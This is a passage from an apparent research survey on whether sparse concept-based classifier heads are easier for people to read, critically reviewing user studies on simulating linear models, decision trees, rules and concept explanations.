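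These experiments are among the closest to a test of NEC on people, and they support the idea that fewer visible weights are easier to simulate. But they suggest that eight weights were already too many. People who saw eight weights may have been unable or unwilling to do the arithmetic, while those who saw none could rely on the predictions they had seen during practice. The experiments can't show whether five weights would be manageable, because the researchers tested only two and eight. A linear head for 200 bird species also requires up to 200 such sums, not just one.

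Being able to simulate the model didn't make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a two-feature model with its weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Both groups would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds more than a million dollars for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction is far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing the weights might be expected to help them notice the error.

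This effect depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected its errors. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price, but the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

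Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distract people from unusual features of the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could simulate the model well may also have anchored on the high price they had just worked out. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. That experiment also used only the two-feature model, so two visible weights were enough to produce the effect. Making a head smaller may therefore do little to help people catch its errors.

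The visible weights did help the researchers, who came up with the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights how much an extra bathroom was worth. Reading weights may be more useful for finding likely failures across a whole model than for using the model case by case.

### Five features from a sparse or a dense layer

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the behaviour of the sparse layers that many concept heads now use. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pictures of five features that an image network used to recognise a class, with each feature's weight but not the class's name. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. A choice was correct if the network gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class.

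People were right 63.0% of the time with features from a sparse layer and 35.6% of the time with features from a dense layer, which is little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. These figures come from about 1,000 tasks per layer, each done by up to five people. The researchers counted the majority choice, giving more weight to confident answers, so a single person might do worse.

People did more than recognise the object. In some tasks, the photograph with the highest probability showed something from another class. In those tasks, people still chose correctly 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer, compared with 30.6% with the dense one.

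But the experiment did not test how hard it is to read a whole layer. The sparse layer had an average of 39 features per class and the dense layer had 2,048, but in either case the researchers showed participants only five, drawn at random from those with substantial weights. Participants therefore read the same amount for both layers, and the main difference was how well five features represented the whole decision. The sparse layer's features may also have been easier to interpret.

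This result supports training a head to be sparse if users will see only part of it, as Srivastava and colleagues' test of top-five explanations also suggested. The result doesn't show that people can work with all 39 features. Choosing among three photographs for one class is also much easier than predicting which of 1,000 classes the network will choose.

Wong and colleagues also ran two experiments on debugging. In one, people looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature and tried to describe what the photographs had in common. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases when the feature came from the sparse layer.

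In the other experiment, people saw photographs that the model with the sparse layer had misclassified, along with pictures of its most active features for the correct and the predicted class. They said the feature for the predicted class was present in 70.7% of the photographs, compared with 16.6% for randomly chosen features. So people can often see what misled the model. The researchers didn't repeat this with a dense layer, so the result isn't evidence that sparsity is the reason people can see it.

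### Tables, trees and rules

Other studies have compared different forms of model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, rules with ordinary conditions, and rules with "oblique" conditions, which test a weighted sum of several inputs.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) summarises the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues. Business students with no experience of any of these forms classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues measured accuracy, response time and confidence, and the results favoured decision tables in which every input fits exactly one column.

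The waterbird head could be written as such a table, with one column for each of its tree's four leaves. Counting columns and leaves would give the table and the tree the same readability score, because the count doesn't depend on how they arrange the information. Such tables also avoid the overlaps and gaps that make some rule sets ambiguous.

It is less clear that tables are better in general. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study by Subramanian and others in which people preferred trees to tables for games, whereas Huysmans and colleagues used credit scoring. Lage and colleagues also cite Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), who found that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered list. Counting the rules alone would not capture that difference either.

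### Which properties of a tree slow people down

Piltaver and colleagues used only decision trees and varied the tree. Their 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, other IT specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and amphibians, using properties like whether they have feathers.

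| Task | What respondents did | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the tree's label for an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Decide which properties must change, must stay the same or don't matter for the animal to get another label | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a whole class | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find an unusual property of some members of a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

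The first task is simulation, and the second is the harder kind of counterfactual question that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. The average times aren't fully comparable, because explaining required more mouse clicks. In the validation task, respondents checked a claim about a whole class of animals, such as "all amphibians have a backbone", instead of the label for one animal. This is closer to what someone does when approving a model before use.

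The most important factor was what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer the question. In the classification task, they made 18 comparisons in which question depth increased while the number of leaves and the number of branches per node stayed about the same. Response time rose significantly in 13 of them, and perceived difficulty in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and mostly when the question wasn't trivial. Neither factor significantly affected accuracy.

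For simulation, these results support measuring the path an input takes rather than the whole tree. Slack and colleagues apply a similar idea to other kinds of model by counting the operations needed for one input. For validation and discovery, the number of leaves mattered almost as much as question depth, because respondents had to look at a larger part of the tree.

The number of leaves was a much better guide to people's opinions of whole trees. Respondents rated how easy 11 trees were to understand, and Piltaver and colleagues compared the average ratings with several measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings got worse in exact proportion to the measure:

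| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Branches per node | 0.17 |

Depth predicted the ratings poorly, although papers often report it. Respondents had no clear preference between two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4. Because the study used only 11 small trees and averaged ratings over many people, the 0.97 for leaves probably overstates how well leaf count predicts any one person's opinion.

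Piltaver and colleagues also propose a measure based on the number of branches at each node. It adds up these numbers along the path to each leaf, then averages the sums, weighting each leaf by the share of training examples that end there. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.94. In a binary tree, this measure is twice the average path length, so the correlation gives some support for using average path length to measure the whole tree.

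On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31 points, a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Improving the layout may therefore gain more approval than removing over half the leaves, even though a better layout would not change the usual counts.

People were also slower and less accurate at checking negated statements than positive ones, and negation had a larger effect than question depth, leaves or branches. Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding negation in models where possible. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because the negation in their test was in the statements people checked, not in the tree. If the effect holds for rules, counting "no webbed feet" and "webbed feet" as one condition each treats a harder condition as equal to an easier one. The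 same may apply to linear heads that give reasons such as "NOT red shoulders".

### When people prefer longer rules

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments about rules from 390 people. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four domains.

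They distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A model that always predicts the most common label is very easy to apply, but few people would find it a satisfying explanation.

A longer rule may be more convincing because it mentions more of what people associate with the label. "Webbed feet, a long bill and a white belly" may sound more like a waterbird than "webbed feet" alone. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their findings to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. They also cite research in which experts were more willing to accept rules whose conditions pointed in the expected direction, which is unrelated to length.

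This result is compatible with the extra time per line that Lage and colleagues found, since a person can find a longer rule more convincing and still take longer to apply it. A researcher who asks users which of two explanations they prefer is mainly measuring plausibility, and users may prefer the head that is harder to simulate.

Other evidence for larger models is harder to interpret. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of trees and rule sets from six learning algorithms. Lage and colleagues cite the study as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable, but according to Piltaver and colleagues, it found that understandability fell as complexity rose. The relationship may have varied between the models in the study. The students gave opinions about the models, so the study doesn't show how well they could have used them.

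A 2013 study by Kulesza and others, which Lage and colleagues also cite, provides a better argument for including more. The study found that complete explanations were important for people to understand how a recommendation system worked. This finding concerns how much of a system an explanation covers, not how large the system is, so it is a reason to avoid shortening an explanation by leaving out weights that affect the prediction.

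Opinions seem to track performance better when people have just used the model. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, extra lines and intermediate concepts made people rate the rules as harder to use, which matched their effects on response time. But participants may have valued speed because they received a fixed $3, so finishing sooner meant earning more per hour. Piltaver and colleagues, who didn't pay respondents, also found that perceived difficulty rose with response time, but they encouraged speed by showing respondents how their performance compared with others'.

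People's stated confidence in a model can differ from how closely they follow its predictions. In the first apartment experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

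### Who took part and what they knew

The times Lage and colleagues report come from people who could already handle logical rules fairly well, because the practice questions filtered out more than half of the recruits. The researchers note that the tasks were hard for laypeople because such models are intended for experts. People who failed the practice questions might have needed much longer or made more mistakes, and longer rule sets might have affected them differently.

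Experts might do better than crowd workers, but how much better probably depends on the task. In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, people with a doctorate in data mining answered 96% of the "explain" questions correctly, compared with 83% for students. In the "discover" task, the figures were 89% and 64%, but the two groups did equally well at validation. These experts all knew a lot about decision trees, whereas a doctor or bird expert may know the concepts well without ever having read one.

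Knowledge of the subject could make a model easier or harder to simulate and verify. A radiologist who reads a head for knee arthritis knows how bone spurs relate to a narrowed joint space, which might make long rules easier to remember and wrong rules easier to spot. But the radiologist might also answer from medical knowledge instead of following the rules, and so mispredict the model where the two disagree. Experiments about aliens cannot measure either effect, because they deliberately remove prior knowledge. Piltaver and colleagues used familiar animals, but their trees came from real data about those animals, so general knowledge and the tree would usually have led to the same answer.

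The inputs were also simpler than those of most concept heads. The aliens and animals had yes-or-no features, such as coughing or having feathers. A concept head often receives scores such as 0.6 for "webbed feet", sometimes rescaled so that zero means average. The apartments had numerical features, but these were familiar quantities such as square footage and number of bathrooms. None of these experiments tested whether people can work with concept scores that have no everyday meaning.

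Finally, the largest models tested had only ten lines, eleven leaves or eight visible weights, while heads for the 200 bird species have around 750 conditions, up to 256 leaves, or 1,000 weights even at NEC=5. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees. An extra second per line may be a fair estimate when a model grows from nine rules to ten, but someone faced with hundreds may skip rules, guess or give up.

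## Studies of people reading concept explanations

In the experiments on aliens, apartments and animals, participants received the inputs along with the model, so they didn't have to look at an alien and decide whether it was calm. But the inputs to a concept head are another network's predictions about a photograph, and a person looking at the same photograph may see something different.

Suppose a brown pelican is floating on a lake with its feet under water. The model may still score webbed feet at 0.9, because similar birds in its training data had them, and long bill at 0.9. The linear waterbird head's weighted sum of these scores is 2.7, above the threshold of 2.5. Two readers can then do the arithmetic correctly and give different answers. One who uses the displayed scores also gets 2.7 and answers "waterbird", while one who judges the concepts from the photograph sees no feet, gets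 1, and answers "not a waterbird".

A study of concept explanations can therefore measure how well people use the head, how well the concepts match what people see, or a mixture of the two.

### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had people judge the concepts themselves. They took an ordinary network that sorts photographs into types of scene and fitted weighted sums of concepts, which have the same form as a linear head, to predict its answers. The total for "golf course", for example, starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a building, a wall or a road lowers the total. A photograph with only grass and sky gets 8.17.

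The researchers recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk. For each photograph, most participants ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts they could see in it. The interface recalculated the totals for four types of scene after every tick, and participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each type of scene instead of concepts.

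| What participants saw | Participants | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that they ticked | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | n/a | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often participants' ticks gave the network's scene the highest total. It doesn't use the scene that participants chose. Guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time.

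This was a very easy version of simulation, because the computer did all the adding and there were four scenes to compare instead of the network's 365. The researchers also used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the network's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants' ticks still led to the wrong scene about a third of the time. All of these errors came from mistakes in recognising concepts, so even a perfectly readable head would not have prevented them.

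Each concept beyond the first eight added about 1.2 seconds, and people overlooked more of the concepts present when lists were longer. But their ticks led to the right scene about equally often with 8 concepts and with 32, perhaps because each concept matters less when many contribute to the total, so overlooking one has less effect. The study may also have been too small to detect a difference of a few points, since the standard deviations were between 22 and 30 points. For the same reason, the lead of 3 to 5 points over example photographs is weak evidence that concepts helped.

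The drop in recognition may not be due to length alone, because the longer lists also contained harder concepts. One 32-concept list included both "stairs" and "stairway", both "pot" and "flowerpot", and the obscure "trade name". Someone who ticks "stairs" but not "stairway" has arguably recognised everything in the picture but still loses a point. Comparing how well each group recognised the eight concepts on the shortest list would help separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

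### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This number comes from a different part of the study, in which participants said whether they would prefer an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A bar chart showed them how often each explanation agreed with the network (its fidelity), and larger explanations agreed more often. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4.

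The median preference was therefore 16 concepts, and almost three quarters of participants chose 16 or fewer. The number 32 stands out mainly because the next option was 64. Participants couldn't choose 40 or 50, and none had to recognise 64 concepts, so the study can't show that performance gets worse beyond 32. It did find that recognition was already falling between 8 and 16.

The choice also depended on the bar chart. One participant preferred 16 because the further gain in agreement was small, and another chose 32 because it was "the most correct" of the options. With a different network, the bars would have had different heights and people might have chosen differently. A concept head would have no such bars, because its weights always agree with its predictions. The user would have to give up accuracy, instead of agreement, to get a shorter list.

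Later papers have sometimes overstated the preference. *Clarity* cites the study as showing that users prefer "a handful of concepts per explanation", although 54% of participants chose 16 or 32.

The limit also applies to the whole list of concepts, while NEC counts the weights for each class. In the practice example, the total for one scene used eight concepts from the list and the total for another used two. A bird model at NEC=5 is within the limit if a user looks only at the five reasons for one species. But at NEC=5, the model of De Santis and colleagues uses 253 concepts across all 200 species, so a user who had to tick concepts before comparing the species would have a list about eight times the limit.

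### The Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos developed a measure that takes the correctness of concepts into account, and named both the measure and their 2026 paper Clarity. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Sparsity** (S) is the average share of concepts that are inactive for an image.
- **Precision** (P) is the average share of active concepts that human annotators marked as present in that image.
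- **Accuracy** (A) is the share of images that the model labels correctly.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, so it is low if any of the three is low. On the CUB birds, one model had a sparsity of 0.837, a precision of 0.153 and an accuracy of 0.832, which gives a Clarity of about 0.33. Another had a sparsity of 0.966, a precision of 0.538 and an accuracy of 0.775, which gives a Clarity of 0.72. The first model labels more birds correctly, but annotators marked only about one in seven of its active concepts as present.

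The two models' explanations for a photograph of a cactus wren show the difference. The high-Clarity model used 12 concepts, 6 of which were correct. The more accurate model used 27, but only 2 were correct, so a reader checking them against the photograph would reject nearly all of them.

A sparse head does not guarantee high precision. When the researchers trained Label-Free CBM with the 312 bird attributes as its concepts, 96% of concepts were inactive for a typical image, but precision was only 0.17. Post-hoc CBM, another model with a sparse linear head, had a precision of 0.11. Picking attributes at random would give about 0.10, since roughly a tenth of them are present in a typical photograph.

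These low values may be a slightly unfair measure of the two models. The researchers counted a concept as active if its contribution to the predicted class was large, whether positive or negative. If a model predicts a class partly because the bird does *not* have a red bill, "red bill" can count as an active concept that is absent from the image, and therefore as a mistake. The researchers also point out that both methods were meant for large, automatically generated concept lists.

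Another weakness is that the sparsity term hardly responds to the length of an explanation. The high-Clarity model uses about 11 of the 312 attributes per image. If it used 21 with the same precision and accuracy, a reader would have about twice as much to check, but Clarity would fall only from 0.717 to 0.711. The term also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Five active concepts give a sparsity of 0.90 in a vocabulary of 50 concepts and 0.999 in a vocabulary of 5,000.

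### Trust in eight models

To test whether Clarity matches human judgment, the researchers recruited 50 people to judge 30 images each. For each image, participants saw the active concepts and how strongly each one counted for or against the model's prediction. They then rated whether the prediction was right, from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"). The researchers averaged these ratings for each model and called the result trust.

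| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

The study gives some evidence that people care about correct concepts, but very little evidence that they don't care about short explanations.

The correlations compare one average per model, so the 1,500 judgments become only eight data points. The researchers drew 100 images and 800 image-model pairs, which implies eight models, and the p-values in the table match that number. With so few points, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9, so sparsity might not matter or might matter a great deal. The researchers conclude that Clarity tracks trust significantly better than the usual measures do, but eight models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.97 from one of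 0.94.

The eight models also fall into two families. Models in the first learned their concepts from the human annotations, while those in the second used CLIP to estimate how well each concept's name matched the image. Average trust was 0.79 for the first family and −0.03 for the second. Average Clarity was 0.56 and 0.25, with little variation within each family. Any property that differs sharply between the two families would therefore correlate strongly with trust. This split may also explain the negative correlation for accuracy, since the CLIP-based models were often more accurate despite their poor concepts.

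Without sparsity, Clarity is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, and its correlation with trust was the same to four decimal places. When the researchers varied the weights of the three parts, the best combinations gave sparsity the least weight. These results fit with how little the sparsity term responds to length, so they aren't evidence that length is unimportant to readers.

This kind of sparsity is unrelated to NEC. The models switch off concepts separately for each image, and their training doesn't push the linear head's weights to zero. All eight could have an NEC close to 312 and still differ in sparsity. The study therefore can't show whether people find a head with five weights per class easier to read than one with thirty.

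Trust is also a different outcome from simulation or verification. Participants only had to guess whether the prediction was correct, and the trust score averages their guesses, right or wrong. A model whose explanations always look convincing would get a high score even when it mislabels the bird. A more useful measure would be how often people trusted correct predictions and distrusted wrong ones.

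### Changing concepts and watching the label

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied people who used a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. In one experiment, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology looked at ten photographs and decided whether each showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack while a model suggested moves.

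The clinicians and half of the blackjack players had a slider for each concept. Moving a slider changed the concept's score, and the model immediately updated its label. The heads were two-layer neural networks whose weights nobody saw, so people could only try out changes, as with the models by Koh and colleagues.

For blackjack, the researchers trained one model that suggested the best move 99% of the time and another that managed 81%. About 13 people played in each group. The table shows how often players chose the best move, leaving out the groups that also saw heat maps of the image:

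| What players had | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, but never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts made significantly better moves than those who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). They also agreed with the model more often (p = 0.036). Using the sliders did not significantly improve their moves.

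The researchers report that the sliders also increased agreement, but this result is hard to interpret. They counted a player as agreeing if the chosen move matched any label the model had given, before or after the slider changes, so moving a slider created more chances to agree. By this count, agreement was 86.7% with the sliders and 77.1% without them. Agreement with the model's original suggestion was practically the same, at 76.7% with the sliders and 77.1% without them. Some players may have moved the sliders until the model agreed with them.

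The clinicians showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's original label 65.6% of the time when they changed concepts and 81.8% of the time when they didn't (p = 0.03). Since the model was right about 70% of these photographs, Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped clinicians trust it about as much as it deserved. But clinicians who already disagree with a label have more reason to change concepts. Agreeing with the model as often as it is right is also useful only if clinicians agree in the cases where it is right. Clinicians who used the sliders were correct 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 12 people.

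These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them and put each one above 0.05. It is plausible that seeing concepts helps, but a larger study is needed to test this.

Only 14 of the 93 changes clinicians made with the sliders altered the model's label, and only 29 of the players' 243 did. People often moved a concept back close to its earlier value, which suggests that they were exploring. Someone who could read the head would know in advance which concepts were worth changing, but these users had to find out by trial and error. Furby and colleagues recommend that models present their reasoning without users having to probe for it.

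Corrections also helped the models less than expected. Koh and colleagues had shown that labels improve when a program replaces predicted concepts with their true values. When people made the corrections, the concepts often became more accurate, but the labels improved only for the inaccurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think people and the models rely on different concepts. They cite a 2023 study by Barker and others in which people identified widely varying concepts, and a model did worse with those concepts than with its own.

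Saralajew and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this result. The head learns how to use each score from the scores the model produces. If the score for "curved beak" actually reflects the species as a whole, the head learns to use it as evidence about the species. If a person then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the corrected score means something different from what the head learned.

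The study by Furby and colleagues shows that people can find concepts useful when the head is a neural network they cannot read. It provides little evidence about the size of heads, because it did not compare a small one with a large one.

### Two lists of five concepts

In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with a strong background in machine learning to compare explanations from the paper's model with those from Label-Free CBM. The paper's model has a gate that keeps only the strongest concepts for each image, so an average of 42 concepts can affect a decision on ImageNet, compared with thousands in Label-Free CBM.

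Participants did not see this difference. For each image, they saw each model's five most important concepts, with a description and example pictures for each, but the researchers removed the numbers that show how much each concept contributed. Participants then rated which explanation was more comprehensible. Over 200 comparisons, they strongly preferred the model by Schrodi and colleagues.

Both lists had five entries, so length can't explain the preference. It probably reflects which concepts were listed. For a photograph of a broom beside a lake, which both models misclassified, Label-Free CBM's reasons included "wind instrument" and "bagpipe". Its concepts often fit the predicted label but are absent from the picture, while the other model's concepts usually describe something in it. Srivastava and colleagues point out that Label-Free CBM's concept list even contains some that no picture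 could show, such as "loud music".

The way the concepts were presented may also have affected the results. The example pictures for the model by Schrodi and colleagues were the image patches that activated each concept most strongly. Label-Free CBM defines its concepts in words, so the researchers used a separate network to find pictures that matched them. A poor match would make its explanation look worse for reasons unrelated to the model itself.

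Participants judged how comprehensible the explanations seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to simulation. The five concepts may also have left out a large part of the decision, especially for Label-Free CBM, and participants could not tell how much was missing.

### Why concepts have to be correct

A reader can check that a label follows from the concept scores on the screen even if every score is wrong. For example, they can verify that the floating pelican's total is 2.7 without looking at the bird. But to predict the model's answer from a photograph, or to understand what in the photograph led to it, they need the scores to reflect the concepts as they understand them.

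That requirement is hard to meet for the bird photographs. In the usual version of the dataset, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, whether or not the features are visible. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels matched what annotators had recorded for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, or 84% when they counted only the annotators' most confident answers. A model that matches the species-level labels much more often than that must be giving high scores to features that nobody can see in the photograph, as in the pelican example.

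They also trained several classifiers to identify the species from the annotators' answers alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. If that is close to the highest accuracy possible from those answers, it also limits how well people can simulate these models. Suppose a reader records concepts as the annotators did, makes no calculation errors, and names the right species 37.5% of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time can agree with that reader on at most 62.5% of the photographs. Reducing the head from thirty weights per class to five would not raise that limit.

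A single Mechanical Turk worker labelled each photograph, and some marked features of the body or tail when only the head was visible, so experts might recognise the concepts better. Labelling errors also affect the precision term in Clarity, which treats the workers' labels as the truth. A model can lose precision for correctly detecting a feature that the worker missed.

Concepts can also be hard for a network to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that scene concepts were usually harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. The median score, corrected for how common each item is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All five of the main concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "bathtub", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it is doubtful that a network identifies a bathroom by finding those objects first. The researchers recommend using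 only concepts that are easier to learn than the label. This would remove many impressive-sounding explanations, but the rest would be more likely to describe what the model does.

The four studies therefore provide evidence about different things:

| Study | What varied | What people did | What it provides evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Number of concepts on the list, and probably their difficulty | Recognised concepts, predicted the output, chose a preferred length | Length of the concept list |
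| *Clarity* | Correctness and number of active concepts | Guessed whether the model was right | Correctness of the concepts |
| Furby and colleagues | Whether people saw concepts and could change them | Made decisions with the model's help | Usefulness of concepts and sliders |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Which five concepts appeared | Rated comprehensibility | Choice and presentation of concepts |

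Of the four studies, only the one by Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately varied size, and in that study a computer did the part of the work that depends on the number of weights. None of the four varied the number of nonzero weights while keeping the concepts the same and leaving the calculation to the reader.

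## Measures that apply to every kind of head

Finding out whether five weights are easier to read than five rules or a tree of depth 5 requires a measure that applies to every kind of head. Varying only the number of weights would show how much harder a linear head becomes to read as it grows, but not how it compares with other kinds. Researchers have tried counting the steps a computer takes to run a model, fitting a formula to people's answers, calculating how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about the model, and giving the model to a language model to read.

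### Counting the steps in one prediction

Slack and colleagues counted the operations a program performs when it runs a model on one input. They wrote plain Python versions of the prediction code for decision trees, logistic regression (a linear model with a yes-or-no output) and neural networks. A second program recorded every arithmetic and true-or-false operation as the code ran.

In a tree, each test takes three operations, because the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and decides which branch to take. In the example tree, a path of depth 5 takes 17 operations (6 arithmetic and 11 true-or-false), and a path of depth 10 takes 32 (11 arithmetic and 21 true-or-false). Both totals are two more than three times the depth, so for trees this count gives no information beyond path length. It is useful for comparing trees with other models.

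The operation count depends too much on programming details for that purpose. By the same formula, the waterbird tree takes 5, 8 or 11 operations, or 7.25 on average if all eight birds are equally common. The linear waterbird head takes 6 operations (3 multiplications, 2 additions and a comparison with the threshold), so it looks slightly easier than the tree. Adding a lookup for each concept brings its total to 9, which makes it look harder.

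Sparsity lowers the operation count only if the code skips zeros. Otherwise, a program does the same work for a weight of zero as for any other weight, so a head with five nonzero weights per class gets the same count as a dense one. Every operation also counts the same, however hard it is. One participant's worksheet included multiplying −218 by 0.2, which counts as one operation, as does checking whether a branch has ended.

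Slack and colleagues tested the count on 1,000 people, whom they recruited online. Each person saw a tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden units, in random order. The researchers trained the models on made-up data with two to five inputs, so prior knowledge was no help. For each model, people worked out the yes-or-no output for one input, then answered a counterfactual question in which one value had changed slightly. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a basic addition problem and said they had fully tried to answer correctly:

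| Correct answers | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) | 50% |
| Counterfactual question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) | 50% |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) | 25% |

People did significantly better with trees than with the other two models. Logistic regression was not significantly easier to simulate than the neural network, but people did better with it on the counterfactual question. Their answers to that question about the network were not significantly better than guessing.

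Response time rose with the number of operations, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that accuracy would fall, but it clearly did so only for trees. The operation counts for logistic regression and neural networks covered a narrower range, and some people may not have understood those tasks. The ranges for these two models also didn't overlap, so it is hard to tell whether people found the networks harder because of the number of operations or because of the kind of model.

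Some people spent more than half an hour simulating a network, and people consistently failed on the largest networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models above about 100 operations, although they had no trees or logistic regressions of that size for comparison. A linear head for 200 bird species at NEC=5 needs 1,000 multiplications, plus additions and comparisons.

The on-screen format probably affected the results too. People saw the trees as diagrams. For the other models, they filled in worksheets with a blank for each product and sum, with one page per layer for the neural network. Because the method was laid out for them, people had only to do the arithmetic, so they would probably score below 60% with just a list of weights. The worksheets for logistic regression and the neural network also looked much alike, which the researchers suggest may be why people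 simulated the two models about equally well.

The logistic regression worksheet contained an unnecessary step. After finding the total, people had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5. It is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so a worksheet without this step would have made the same model quicker to simulate. For the counterfactual question, people saw their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. The trees may therefore have done better partly because they were shown as diagrams rather than worksheets, which would fit the preference for drawn trees that Piltaver and colleagues found.

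### A formula fitted to people's answers

Researchers can estimate how hard each operation is to read instead of treating all operations as equal. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) did this for mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Some questions asked for the output given certain inputs, and others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is ever negative. People also rated their confidence in each answer. They collected 334 responses of eight answers each, mostly by contacting universities and posting on social media.

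They grouped formulas with the same features and gave each group a score, the share of correct answers multiplied by average confidence. A linear model fitted to 73 groups gave

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4n − 4.5c

where ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations, o is the number of operations, n is the number of operations that go beyond basic arithmetic (such as sines), and c is how often one of those applies directly to the result of another.

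The sum in the linear waterbird head, 2 × webbed feet + long bill + white belly, has three variables, one constant and three operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2. Each further concept with its own weight lowers the score by 1.8 points, because it adds a variable, a constant, a multiplication and an addition. Taking the sine of the whole sum lowers the score by 4.1 points, and taking the sine of that lowers it by another 8.6, almost as much as five weighted concepts. A symbol count would not reflect these larger drops, because each sine adds only one symbol.

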